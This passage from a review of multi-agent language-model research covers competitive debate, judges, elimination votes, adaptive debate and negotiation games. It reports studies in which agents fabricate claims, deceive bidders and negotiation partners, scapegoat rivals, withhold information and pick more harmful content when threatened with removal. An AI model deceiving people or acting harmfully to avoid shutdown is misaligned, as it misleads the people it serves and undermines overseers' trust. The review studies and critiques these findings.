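Ma and colleagues also asked the agents to reflect on their conduct, telling each agent in one interview that it had won and in another that it had lost. The answers varied too much between the two studies to reveal stable attitudes. When told it had lost, o3 accepted its punishment in every interview in the four-agent study but in only 1.3% of those in the ten-agent study, where it nearly always named another agent as more deserving. The interview question prompted agents to name one.

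### Fair, biased and peer judges

The fair judge scored the proposals after each round and gave advice that all the agents could read. It reduced over-competition on every task and raised factuality on both writing tasks, though not to the level of ordinary debate.

On BrowseComp-Plus, however, accuracy halved to 0.10, and in the ten-agent group it fell from 0.23 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search requires. The judge's instructions may also have contributed. They did not include the correct answer, and they asked the judge to rate each response for clarity and confidence as well as likely accuracy, so even an impartial judge could steer a group towards a clear, confident mistake.

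Ma and colleagues did not add this judge to an ordinary debate, so the loss of accuracy may be unrelated to rivalry. The result does show that agents can become less combative and less accurate at the same time.

The biased judge had instructions to favour one agent whatever it wrote, to praise its proposals and to avoid specific suggestions. With this judge, the agents flattered more, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They also used alarmist language less often and attacked one another less, but o3 and Grok 4 boasted slightly more. Flattery here is a way to compete, unlike sycophantic agreement between partners.

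In a third version, the agents voted for the worst proposal and eliminated its author. The four behaviour scores average 0.70 on persuasion and 0.59 on research questions, close to the 0.71 and 0.55 with the fair judge. Ma and colleagues report no factuality scores for this version, so it is unclear whether the calmer debates produced better proposals.

The votes became more strategic over time. Between the first and third rounds, scapegoating (voting against an opponent to protect oneself) rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on persuasion and from 0.04 to 0.48 on research questions, on a scale of 0 to 4. Part of the rise may come from the rules. If four agents start and one leaves after each vote, only two remain for the third vote, and an agent that wants to stay has to vote against its only opponent. The mix of agents also changed between rounds. On research questions, Claude Opus 4 always left in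 the first round.

### Rivalry or the threat of removal

Under the survival prompt, only one agent can win and the loser faces removal. The experiment compares this prompt only with one that has neither pressure, so it cannot show which pressure caused the harm. Testing two more versions would help, one that announces a single winner without threatening anyone and one that threatens to remove any agent whose work falls below a fixed standard, however well the others do.

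The evidence that agents lost sight of the task is also weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues call the topic shift consistent, but on research questions it fell from 25.4% to 17.5%. Their formula counts any statistically significant trend, so it would also count responses that moved closer to the topic. The topic shift in ordinary debate is 14.7% on both BrowseComp-Plus and persuasion, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The rise to 80.7% on persuasion is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the rise on BrowseComp-Plus is less certain.

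Newer benchmarks separate the pressures better. *AgentDecept* (2026) has 477 tasks that put an agent under pressure, each paired with a matching task that does not. It also treats self-preservation and pressure to perform as separate categories.

The threat of removal can make agents behave more harmfully even when they have no rival. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose internet memes to post in online communities. Some of the memes contained slurs, invented claims about public figures or calls for violence. When agents had to meet a financial target to stay in the simulation, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39.1% to 60.9%.

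Sakib and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the elimination rule, and less to the rewards or the threatening language. If the same holds in debates, the threat of removal could account for much of what the Hunger Game Debate attributes to competition. But choosing a harmful meme differs from boasting or attacking an opponent. Self-preservation also cannot be the whole explanation, because when three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, their harmful choices rose by another 9.1 points on average.

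### Training models to win an audience

A prompt only describes a contest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the results of one. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the training worked as follows:

1. The model writes two messages about the same thing: a sales pitch for a product, a campaign statement for a candidate, or a social media post about a news story.
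2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 customers, voters or readers with different biographies, who each comment on the messages and choose one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

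| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive messages before training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also wrote more populist campaign statements and more posts that encouraged harmful behaviour. The gains also appeared with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

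The abstract makes the trade-off look worse than the table does. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. It also reports 14.0% more deceptive marketing, or about three extra pitches among 1,024. Finally, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although these results come from different models (Llama and Qwen, respectively) trained by different methods.

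The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

This experiment involves little rivalry. The same model writes both messages and never reads a competitor's message before writing its own. The contest shows which of two drafts an audience prefers, so the deception could come from rewarding approval rather than from competition.

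Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, similarly found that a reward for persuading an audience is enough to produce fabrication, even without a rival. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for raising another model's stated probability of conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

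Warning the models in the prompt reduced misleading and coercive tactics at first, but the effect faded during training. Subtracting points for each use of these tactics cut their number by more than half but made the models less persuasive. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them very good at it but hardly reduced how often they used misleading or coercive tactics.

Agents can also learn to deceive from a contest without further training. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for a client's business. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, which the client could not see. Across six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, between 84% and 94% of single bids contained a false claim even when the instructions did not mention deception. Some agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions. Where the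 rules allowed deception, this raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%, and its bids became more deceptive. The paper does not compare these bids with offers from an agent that has no competitor, so how much of the deception came from rivalry is unknown.

### Milder rivalry

In the simple model of conceding and defending, a small competition weight protects right answers, while a larger one also protects wrong ones. The Hunger Game Debate tested only one strong prompt, so it provides little evidence about small weights. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) studied a milder form of competition. Five small models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters used energy for every word they generated and gained it by answering exam questions. An agent shut down when its energy ran out, but another agent could revive it by donating energy.

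The agents faced the threat of shutdown in both conditions, and only their goal differed. Each agent tried to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. The first goal does not require anyone else to lose, although agents that chose the same question had to split the reward.

With individual goals, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds and earned 1.13 to 1.42 units of energy for each unit they used. With the shared goal, no agent earned as much as it used. The small models gave energy to revive the two larger ones, which used it inefficiently, and some of the donors then shut down too.

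This advantage depended on the cost of running the larger models. When the price per word was the same for every model, no agent shut down or donated. Three agents earned more per unit spent under the shared goal, and two under individual goals. The experiment therefore supports individual goals where helping is wasteful, but it does not show that rivalry generally improves a group's work.

Even when threatened with shutdown, the agents rarely attacked one another. Hansen and colleagues added an action that let an agent, at little loss to itself, make a question worthless to everyone. Only one agent used it, four times in all. Self-serving advice was more common. Agents with individual goals more often recommended the same question to several others, who would have to split the reward, while planning to answer a different one themselves.

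Agents can act as rivals even when they share a goal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), some agents withheld information even though they had been told to cooperate and would have lost nothing by sharing it. When agents could not see how far the others had got, some models treated the task less like a race, but stronger models lost useful information about the group's progress. The models that had been withholding information cooperated more when they received a small bonus for each truthful answer to a request.

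## Combining and switching modes within one task

A system can use more than one mode in a single task. Developers combine modes in three ways:

- Different pairs of agents get different modes. Two agents might search for flights together while a third looks for faults in what they propose.
- The modes follow a fixed order. The agents might search together first and criticize one another's itineraries later.
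- A program chooses a mode afresh in each round, depending on how the search is going.

The word "competition" applies only loosely to most of these systems. One agent criticizes another, but neither gains when the other fails. By Deutsch's test the agents are cooperating throughout, though the kind of help they give varies. An agent can contribute its own work or find fault with its partner's.

### Different modes for different pairs

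Tran and colleagues' main example of a hybrid system is *LEGO* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2023), which assigns roles to five language models. According to *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of systems that reason about causes, a Cause Analyst and an Effect Analyst first gather background facts with help from a Knowledge Master. Tran and colleagues label this stage cooperative and the exchange between the other two models, the Explainer and the Critic, competitive. He, Cao and colleagues call the whole system collaborative, which fits Deutsch's test better.

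In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a similar division of roles on code. A main agent writes the code, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a critic looks for flaws in the review. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds, and the main agent edits the code only after they have settled on a review. This process repeats until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that the code has no flaws.

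Every agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the results on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 77 |
| One agent reviewing its own code | 1 | 77 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75 |
| Three reviewers and one agent that combines their reviews | 5 | 82 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87 |

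The reviewer and critic beat the five-agent system by about five problems. Some of the gain may come from extra revision, because the main agent could edit the code repeatedly with the reviewer and critic but only once in the versions with one or two separate reviewers.

The same pair did worse when the task was to write the review itself. On 100 real code changes, Qiu and Gill compared each system's comments with those of the human reviewers. The pair had an F1 score of 0.457, against 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful complaints and added another of its own. In another, the critic found a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The critic's job was to disagree, but the protocol also pushed the two towards a shared review, which made sycophantic agreement possible.

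Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts. The critic had to accept the review, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern it could not prove. The reviewer had to answer such a concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The F1 score rose to 0.533, compared with 0.503 for two separate reviewers. Because they wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark, the improvement needs testing on other code changes.

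A single prompt can also mix modes within one pair of agents, as ColMAD's does. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses a similar prompt, which assigns the debaters opposite verdicts but asks for "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". It also tells them that the judge values being willing to adopt an opponent's valid points. The prompt doesn't specify how much a debater should care about defending its verdict, so the competition weight depends on how the model interprets the prompt.

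### Cooperation first, criticism later

Mi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *CoopetitiveV*, used a fixed order to write Verilog, a language in which engineers describe digital circuits. They first posted the work in December 2024 as a purely cooperative system called PromptV, and added the competitive stage in a 2025 revision. The revised system works as follows:

1. One agent writes the circuit code from a description. A tool called AutoBench then writes a testbench, which is a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs, and a simulator runs the two together.
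2. If the test fails, a research agent reads the code, the testbench and the error messages, and recommends corrections.
3. Two revision agents follow this advice. One corrects the code, the other corrects the testbench, and the simulator runs again.
4. If the test still fails, the research agent writes new advice. A prosecutor agent scores it, identifies its weaknesses and writes an improved version, which the revision agents follow. This step can happen twice.

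Mi and colleagues added the prosecutor because mistakes spread through the cooperative version. If the research agent misdiagnosed a fault, the revision agents assumed the diagnosis was right and built the mistake into the code.

It makes sense to bring in the prosecutor only after a correction has failed a test, because criticism does most harm when the work is already right. A failed test is better evidence of a problem than a critic's doubts, but it is not conclusive. A model also wrote the testbench, so the test may be wrong when the code is right, or both may contain the same misunderstanding and the faulty code will pass.

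The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. Mi and colleagues made n = 20 attempts at each problem. If c of them were right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A system that succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts has a pass@1 of 50% but a pass@5 of 98.4%. The headline pass@10 scores of about 99% are therefore compatible with many failed attempts, and pass@1 says more about what a user gets from a single run. The table gives pass@1 on the two parts of the VerilogEval benchmark, whose names refer to whether a machine or a person wrote the problem descriptions.

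| Model | Machine: alone | Machine: CoopetitiveV | Human: alone | Human: CoopetitiveV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 26.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 93.9 | 43.5 | 89.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | not given | 97.8 | 75.0 | 94.9 |

Newer models have long since replaced all three. The comparison also does not separate the effect of using several agents from the effects of a simulator and up to three corrections. MAGE, another multi-agent system for Verilog, scored 94.8% on the Human problems with the same Claude model, nearly the same as CoopetitiveV.

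Mi and colleagues tested the prosecutor's contribution by removing it and running the system with GPT-3.5. They report that the system scored higher with the prosecutor on both sets of problems at pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10. Their earlier results make this less convincing. The table compares the pass@1 scores of the cooperative system in *PromptV* (2024) with those of the revised system.

| Model and problems | PromptV | CoopetitiveV |
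|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Machine | 55.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-3.5, Human | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4, Machine | 80.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4, Human | 80.4 | 89.3 |

With GPT-3.5, the two systems also have identical pass@5 and pass@10 scores on the Human problems. If the cooperative system already scored this well, the prosecutor did not improve these scores. The gains with GPT-4 are much larger, perhaps because a stronger model writes better criticism and uses it better. But the prompts or the version of GPT-4 may also have changed between the two papers, and the test without the prosecutor covered only GPT-3.5.

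Even a clear gain would not show that competition helped, because the prosecutor is partly a second adviser. It adds its own suggestions when it finds the advice sound. A fair test would compare the prosecutor with a second cooperative adviser that gets the same information and number of turns.

### A new choice in each round

In CoopetitiveV, a failed test always leads to the same next step. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Coopetition*, instead let each agent choose between collaborating and competing as it works. Their system, AdCo, has three agents solve a mathematics problem one step at a time:

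1. Each agent writes the first step of a solution.
2. A verifier scores each partial solution from 0 to 1. The verifier is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained to judge individual steps of reasoning as well as final answers.
3. Each agent uses a formula to choose a mode for the round.
4. An agent that collaborates takes the partial solution with the highest score among its peers, combines the best parts of it with its own, and adds a step if the problem is still unsolved.
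5. An agent that competes asks the peer with the highest average score so far to criticize its solution. It then corrects any errors and writes the next step.
6. The verifier scores the new partial solutions, and the agents choose again.

The process ends once at least two rounds have passed and all three agents have an answer, or once more than five rounds have passed and enough of them agree. A majority vote then decides the group's answer. If the agents are still working after 20 rounds, the system takes the vote then.

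The formula comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the available plays between the machine that has paid best and those that might pay better. For each mode a, AdCo calculates

Q(a) + C · √(ln N / N(a))

and picks the mode with the higher total. Q(a) is the average change in the agent's verifier score after the rounds in which it used that mode. N is the number of rounds in which it has chosen a mode, and N(a) is the number in which it chose mode a. The second term is a bonus for a mode that the agent has used less. Liu and colleagues set C, the size of this bonus, to √1.5, or about 1.22.

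Suppose an agent has collaborated three times and competed once, so N is 4. The bonuses are

collaborate: 1.22 × √(ln 4 / 3) = 0.83

compete: 1.22 × √(ln 4 / 1) = 1.44

The difference is 0.61. If collaborating has raised the agent's score by 0.05 on average, the agent will now compete unless competing has lowered its score by more than 0.56, which is more than half of the 0-to-1 scale.

The next table shows how far ahead the more-used mode has to be, in average score change, for the agent to choose it again.

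| Rounds in each mode | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.20 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.04 |

The formula implies that the counts reset with each problem. If so, an agent that needs only six or seven rounds will nearly alternate between the modes, and past results will have much influence only on long problems.

The formula also ignores the state of the current solution. Liu and colleagues write Q as a function of the agent's present state, but calculate it by averaging the changes from all earlier rounds. An agent with a nearly finished, high-scoring solution and one that is stuck would make the same choice if their averages and counts were the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to make the rule more sensitive to the state of the solution.

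### What produced the gain

Liu and colleagues tested AdCo on DeepMath-103K, a large collection of difficult mathematics problems. The main team combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 27B, which are all now old models.

| System | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o revising its own work | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 revising its own work | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 revising its own work | 44.0 |
| Mixed team, always collaborating | 43.3 |
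| Mixed team, always competing | 39.5 |
| AdCo, mixed team | 54.0 |
| AdCo, three copies of GPT-4o | 42.7 |
| AdCo, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 | 52.7 |
| AdCo, three copies of Gemma 3 | 51.7 |

AdCo beat both single-mode teams by more than ten points, but filtering out weak partners could alone account for much of that gain. The single-mode teams worked "without AdCo", which apparently means that no verifier picked the best peer to learn from. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of switching modes from the effect of filtering.

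Diversity among the models contributed little, as three copies of DeepSeek came within 1.3 points of the mixed team. But Liu and colleagues ran the same-model teams on only 200 problems, and the mixed team's accuracy varied by about 2.5 points between runs on a sample of that size.

The bandit formula also seems to matter less than the rest of the system. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a simple threshold, so that an agent collaborates if its current score is above 0.5 and competes otherwise.

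| Problems | Bandit formula | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| 600 | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 | 55.70% | 54.08% |

The bandit formula uses only past changes, while the threshold rule uses only the current score. Yet their results differ by only 1.3 to 2.3 points, and both are far above the single-mode teams. Most of the gain therefore probably came from something the two versions share. Two controls that are easy to run would help identify it: a team that switches modes at random, and a team that always collaborates but uses the verifier to choose its partners.

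With the threshold, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one 1,401 times on 1,000 problems, compared with 509 times with the bandit formula. In a student abstract on the same system, Huang, Miin and Liu conclude from the smaller number of corrections that the bandit formula is much more efficient. These numbers are hard to interpret without the number of changes from right to wrong, because an agent that keeps switching adds to the count each time it returns to the right answer. Liu and colleagues do report both numbers for collaborative rounds on 2,000 problems, with 1,016 changes from wrong to right and 102 from right to wrong.

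It is also unclear how useful the verifier's scores are. Liu and colleagues put its accuracy on this dataset below 50%, but argue that even a rough signal can separate good feedback from bad. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang, Miin and colleagues (2025) list a test with a deliberately weakened verifier as future work. Replacing the scores with random numbers would show whether they carry useful information. In that version, Huang, Miin and colleagues also acknowledge that AdCo considerably increases waiting time, the number of model calls and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

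AdCo helped less on other problems and with other teams. On GSM8K-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that were easy for the models, it was no better than GPT-4o alone. On harder problems, three copies of a stronger model, QwQ-32B, scored 80.5% with AdCo, compared with 74.75% for QwQ alone. But when QwQ replaced Gemma in the mixed team, the team scored 52.25%, over 22 points below QwQ alone. Liu and colleagues blame the majority vote, in which two weaker agents can outvote the strongest. Switching modes during the discussion doesn't solve the problem that Pappu and colleagues found in teams with an expert, because every answer still counts equally in the final vote.

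The experiment also provides little evidence about rivalry. An agent that "competes" in AdCo asks its most successful peer for criticism, and that peer is instructed to find mistakes and explain them clearly. The critic gains nothing if the other agent fails. AdCo therefore switches between borrowing a partner's work and asking for a review, and the competition weight is zero in both cases.

### Deciding whether to discuss at all

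Other systems make the simpler choice of whether agents should talk to each other at all. Debating every question can have almost no net effect. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents debated how the parts of written arguments relate to one another. Debating every case improved 249 predictions and worsened 236.

The effect of debate depended on the first agent's confidence. Where its confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved 54 predictions and worsened 41. Where the margin was above 0.8, debate changed 49 predictions, 62% of them for the worse. Restricting debate to the least certain 14% of cases avoided most of the harmful changes and made debate useful overall.

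*iMAD* (2025) trains a small classifier to decide whether to start a debate. One agent answers the question and criticizes its own answer, and the classifier uses this response to predict whether a debate would help. Compared with five other methods, iMAD used up to 92% fewer tokens and was up to 13.5% more accurate.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that combines this decision with a fixed order of modes. The paper starts from two theories that seem to conflict. In a model by Choi and colleagues, each agent treats its peers' answers as votes. If an agent's belief matches the average belief of its peers, a round of discussion leaves its expected confidence in the right answer unchanged. Hu and colleagues proved that discussion can outperform voting if at least one agent starts with an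 answer that clearly fits the truth better than the alternatives. Yoa and colleagues conclude that agents should talk only when a correction is likely.

Their system, LASE, has one agent lead:

1. The leader answers alone.
2. A program checks the probabilities the leader assigned while writing its answer. The leader counts as unsure if it gave any token of the answer a low probability, or if its probabilities were spread over many possible tokens.
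3. If the leader is sure, its answer is final. If not, a peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it.
4. If the leader is still unsure, another peer offers support and the leader revises again. It can then consult an expert.

CoopetitiveV uses the opposite order, with help first and criticism later. An early challenge can stop the leader from building on a mistake, but it can also disrupt work that simple advice would have fixed. Neither system's results show which order is better.

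Yoa and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy LASE should gain over the leader working alone:

gain ≥ P(unsure) · ρ · δ

Here ρ is the chance that at least one consulted peer gives a right answer, and δ is how much such an answer raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, ρ is 0.5, and δ is 0.3, then accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. This result rests on the assumption that a leader who hears no right answer does at least as well, on average, as one who hears no answers. This is a strong assumption because agents in several experiments gave up right answers after reading wrong ones.

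The table shows results with Gemini 2.0 Flash on three sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, followed by the average number of tokens per problem, in thousands.

| Problems | One agent | Vote of seven | Debate among three | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80.0 (0.7) | 86.4 (5.2) | 74.8 (11.8) | 87.2 (1.1) |
| Hardest MATH problems | 55.7 (1.0) | 56.7 (7.4) | 56.0 (20.3) | 57.1 (1.8) |
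| GSM-Symbolic | 88.4 (0.4) | 91.2 (2.6) | 88.6 (5.6) | 93.4 (0.4) |

LASE's reduction in token use is more convincing than its gain in accuracy. On MATH-500, it beat the vote by four problems out of 500, and in three further runs with the supporting peers in random order, its accuracy ranged from 86.6% to 87.2%. But it used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and less than a tenth as many as the debate. Running LASE five times and then taking a vote raised accuracy slightly, to 88.0%, with about as many tokens as the ordinary vote of seven.

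The leader's confidence helps predict when criticism will improve accuracy. In tests on MATH-500 with two models, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the lowest token probability was at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.5. If a critic corrects half of all wrong answers, then by the earlier formula it improves accuracy in the low-confidence group as long as it spoils fewer than 48% of the right answers, and in the high-confidence group as long as it spoils fewer than about 8%.

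About one in seven of the most confident answers in those figures was wrong, and a system that uses the leader's confidence to decide which answers to challenge would never send them to a critic. ColMAD's rule of debating whenever two separate answers differ would catch some of these mistakes, but it requires a second answer to every question and would miss mistakes that both models make.

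## Negotiation and alliances between agents with mixed motives

When all the agents in a group work for one user, any rivalry between them comes from the prompt, the training or the way the system assigns credit. Agents that represent different people have conflicting interests from the start. When a family's agent haggles with an airline's agent over a fare, both sides lose if there is no sale, but every pound the family saves is a pound less for the airline. Researchers usually study such situations as games, where the models still get their goals from a prompt but the rules determine who gains from each choice.

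### Why repeated play can sustain cooperation

Suppose two agents, A and B, look for flights for different families, and each can share or withhold the cheap fares it finds. Sharing helps the other family but adds a competitor for the last cheap seats. The table gives each agent's points for one round, with A's first. The game is a standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
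| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Since withholding always pays more in a single round, both agents withhold and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by sharing.

Now suppose that another round follows each one with probability p, and that each agent shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. An agent that keeps sharing can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p)

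An agent that withholds now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p)

Sharing pays more when p is above 1/2. At p = 0.8, it earns 15 points and withholding earns 9.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language-model agents, points out that the agents must not know which round is the last. If they know, neither has anything to lose by withholding in that round. Since both will withhold then whatever happens earlier, they also have nothing to lose by withholding in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

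Reputation can replace repeated meetings with the same partner. If every later partner can see an agent's record and refuses to share with it if it has withheld before, the agent must still weigh what it gains by withholding now against what later partners would have shared.

Repeated interaction makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. An agent gains nothing by sharing if it expects its partner never to share. The threat of retaliation can also help sellers collude to keep prices high.

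### Rival teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a theory about people, which holds that repeated play and rivalry between groups sustain cooperation better together than either does alone. Six copies of a small model played matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave the same points as the table above and called the choices "action a" and "action b", so that the words would not favour either. There were three kinds of tournament:

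- Repeated play: each agent played all the others and aimed for the highest personal score.
- Group competition: the agents formed two teams of three, played only members of the other team and aimed for the highest team score.
- Both: the agents played teammates as well as rivals, and aimed for the highest team and personal scores.

The table shows how often the agents cooperated, as a percentage of their choices.

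| Model | Repeated play | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21 | 13 | 43 |
| Cogito 14B | 50 | 59 | 55 |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito cooperated most when it played only rivals. It also gave the worst answers to questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have been choosing strategically.

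The team score could explain the increase even without rivalry. Two teammates who cooperate earn their team 6 points, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. An agent that maximizes only the team score should therefore cooperate whatever its teammate does. A tournament with a shared score and no opposing team would show how much rivalry adds.

The two models also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when the prompt did not identify the opponent. In the combined tournament, Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds, compared with 27% under repeated play and 26% under group competition. Tonini and Galke count this as cooperation with strangers, but two of each agent's five opponents were teammates, so an agent had some reason to treat an unknown opponent as a possible teammate.

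### Bargaining over several issues

In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) had six agents negotiate over a building project such as an airport. One agent led the project, another funded it, and the rest included environmentalists and parties whose lives or business the project would affect. They had to settle five issues, with 720 possible deals.

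Each agent had a secret score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. A deal succeeded if it met the minimums of at least five agents, including the leader and the funder. Only about 55 deals met this condition. After 24 turns of discussion, the leader proposed the final deal.

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an agent's aim as a weighted sum:

value of a deal = w · (own score) + Σ wⱼ · (estimated score of party j)

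A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy agent gives its own score much more weight but still wants a deal. A saboteur prefers no deal and gives a negative weight to the score of a party it tries to isolate. The prompts described these aims in words, without the numerical weights. The cooperative prompt, reprinted in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), told agents to empathise with the other parties and look for common interests.

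The table gives the results for GPT-4, the strongest model in the test and now long out of date.

| Agents | Successful final deals (%) |
|---|---|
| All compromising | 81 |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57 |
| Greedy project leader | 27 |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65 |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63 |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58 |

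A greedy agent did the most damage when it was the leader, whose proposal decided the outcome. When another party was greedy, the final deal sometimes gave it more than its share, because the compromising agents adjusted to its demands. The saboteur was less effective when its proposals clearly went against the majority, because the other agents often ignored them. It was more effective when it sided with the leader and the funder against its victim, who then scored lower in the final deal.

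Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each version about 20 times, so the gap between 81% and 63% is only about four games. The test was also stricter with a saboteur present, because all five other parties had to find the deal acceptable. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger drop to 27%.

### Alliances without enforcement

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied agents that can form and break alliances. The agents play a simplified version of the board game Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories. Each player's secret objective is to control two particular regions of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

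On each turn, a player places new troops and may then attack neighbours, send a few troops to help an opponent, and hold one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can promise to send troops, attack someone together or leave each other alone. The rules don't enforce these promises, so a player who breaks one risks only the other players' reactions.

Only one player can win, so the four cannot all gain by cooperating. But any two can improve their chances at the expense of the other two, which gives them a common interest until one of them gets close to winning.

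O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games with six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They changed one player's instructions or options and compared its results with those of unmodified "reference agents" in the same 162 starting positions. GPT-5.2 used the player's private notes to judge which conversations contained deception.

| Change to one player | Games won (%) | Conversations with deception (%) | Promises kept (%) |
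|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.1 | 70.6 |
| No negotiation | 12.3 | – | – |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7 | 7.4 | 77.0 |
| Bargain harder | 30.9 | 30.3 | 63.9 |
| Seek support | 30.9 | 22.9 | 69.6 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7 | 83.0 | 62.2 |

The player that could not negotiate won 20 games instead of 36. Because the other three could still form alliances, this result measures the disadvantage of being the only player left out of the talks, not the value of negotiation to the group.

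Keeping to one partner made agents more reliable, as the theory of repeated play predicts, but they were also prompted to return to that partner "regardless of circumstances". Their win rate fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

The other three prompts added 14 to 17 wins each. Each gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.017 to 0.041), but none would pass a standard correction for testing five changes at once. Neither would the loss from the ban on negotiation (p = 0.013). The gains also depend on the opponents not having such a prompt. If all four players deceived one another, each game would still have one winner, so the average win rate would be 25%.

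### How people played

In 82 of the games, a person played against three agents. O'Neill and colleagues recruited 40 students and staff from their university for these games, then had agents play from the same starting positions.

| Measure | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won (%) | 41.5 | 22.0 | 44.6 |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal (%) | 73.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 |
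| Deals accepted without a counteroffer (%) | 56.3 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept (%) | 65.4 | 70.2 | 77.7 |

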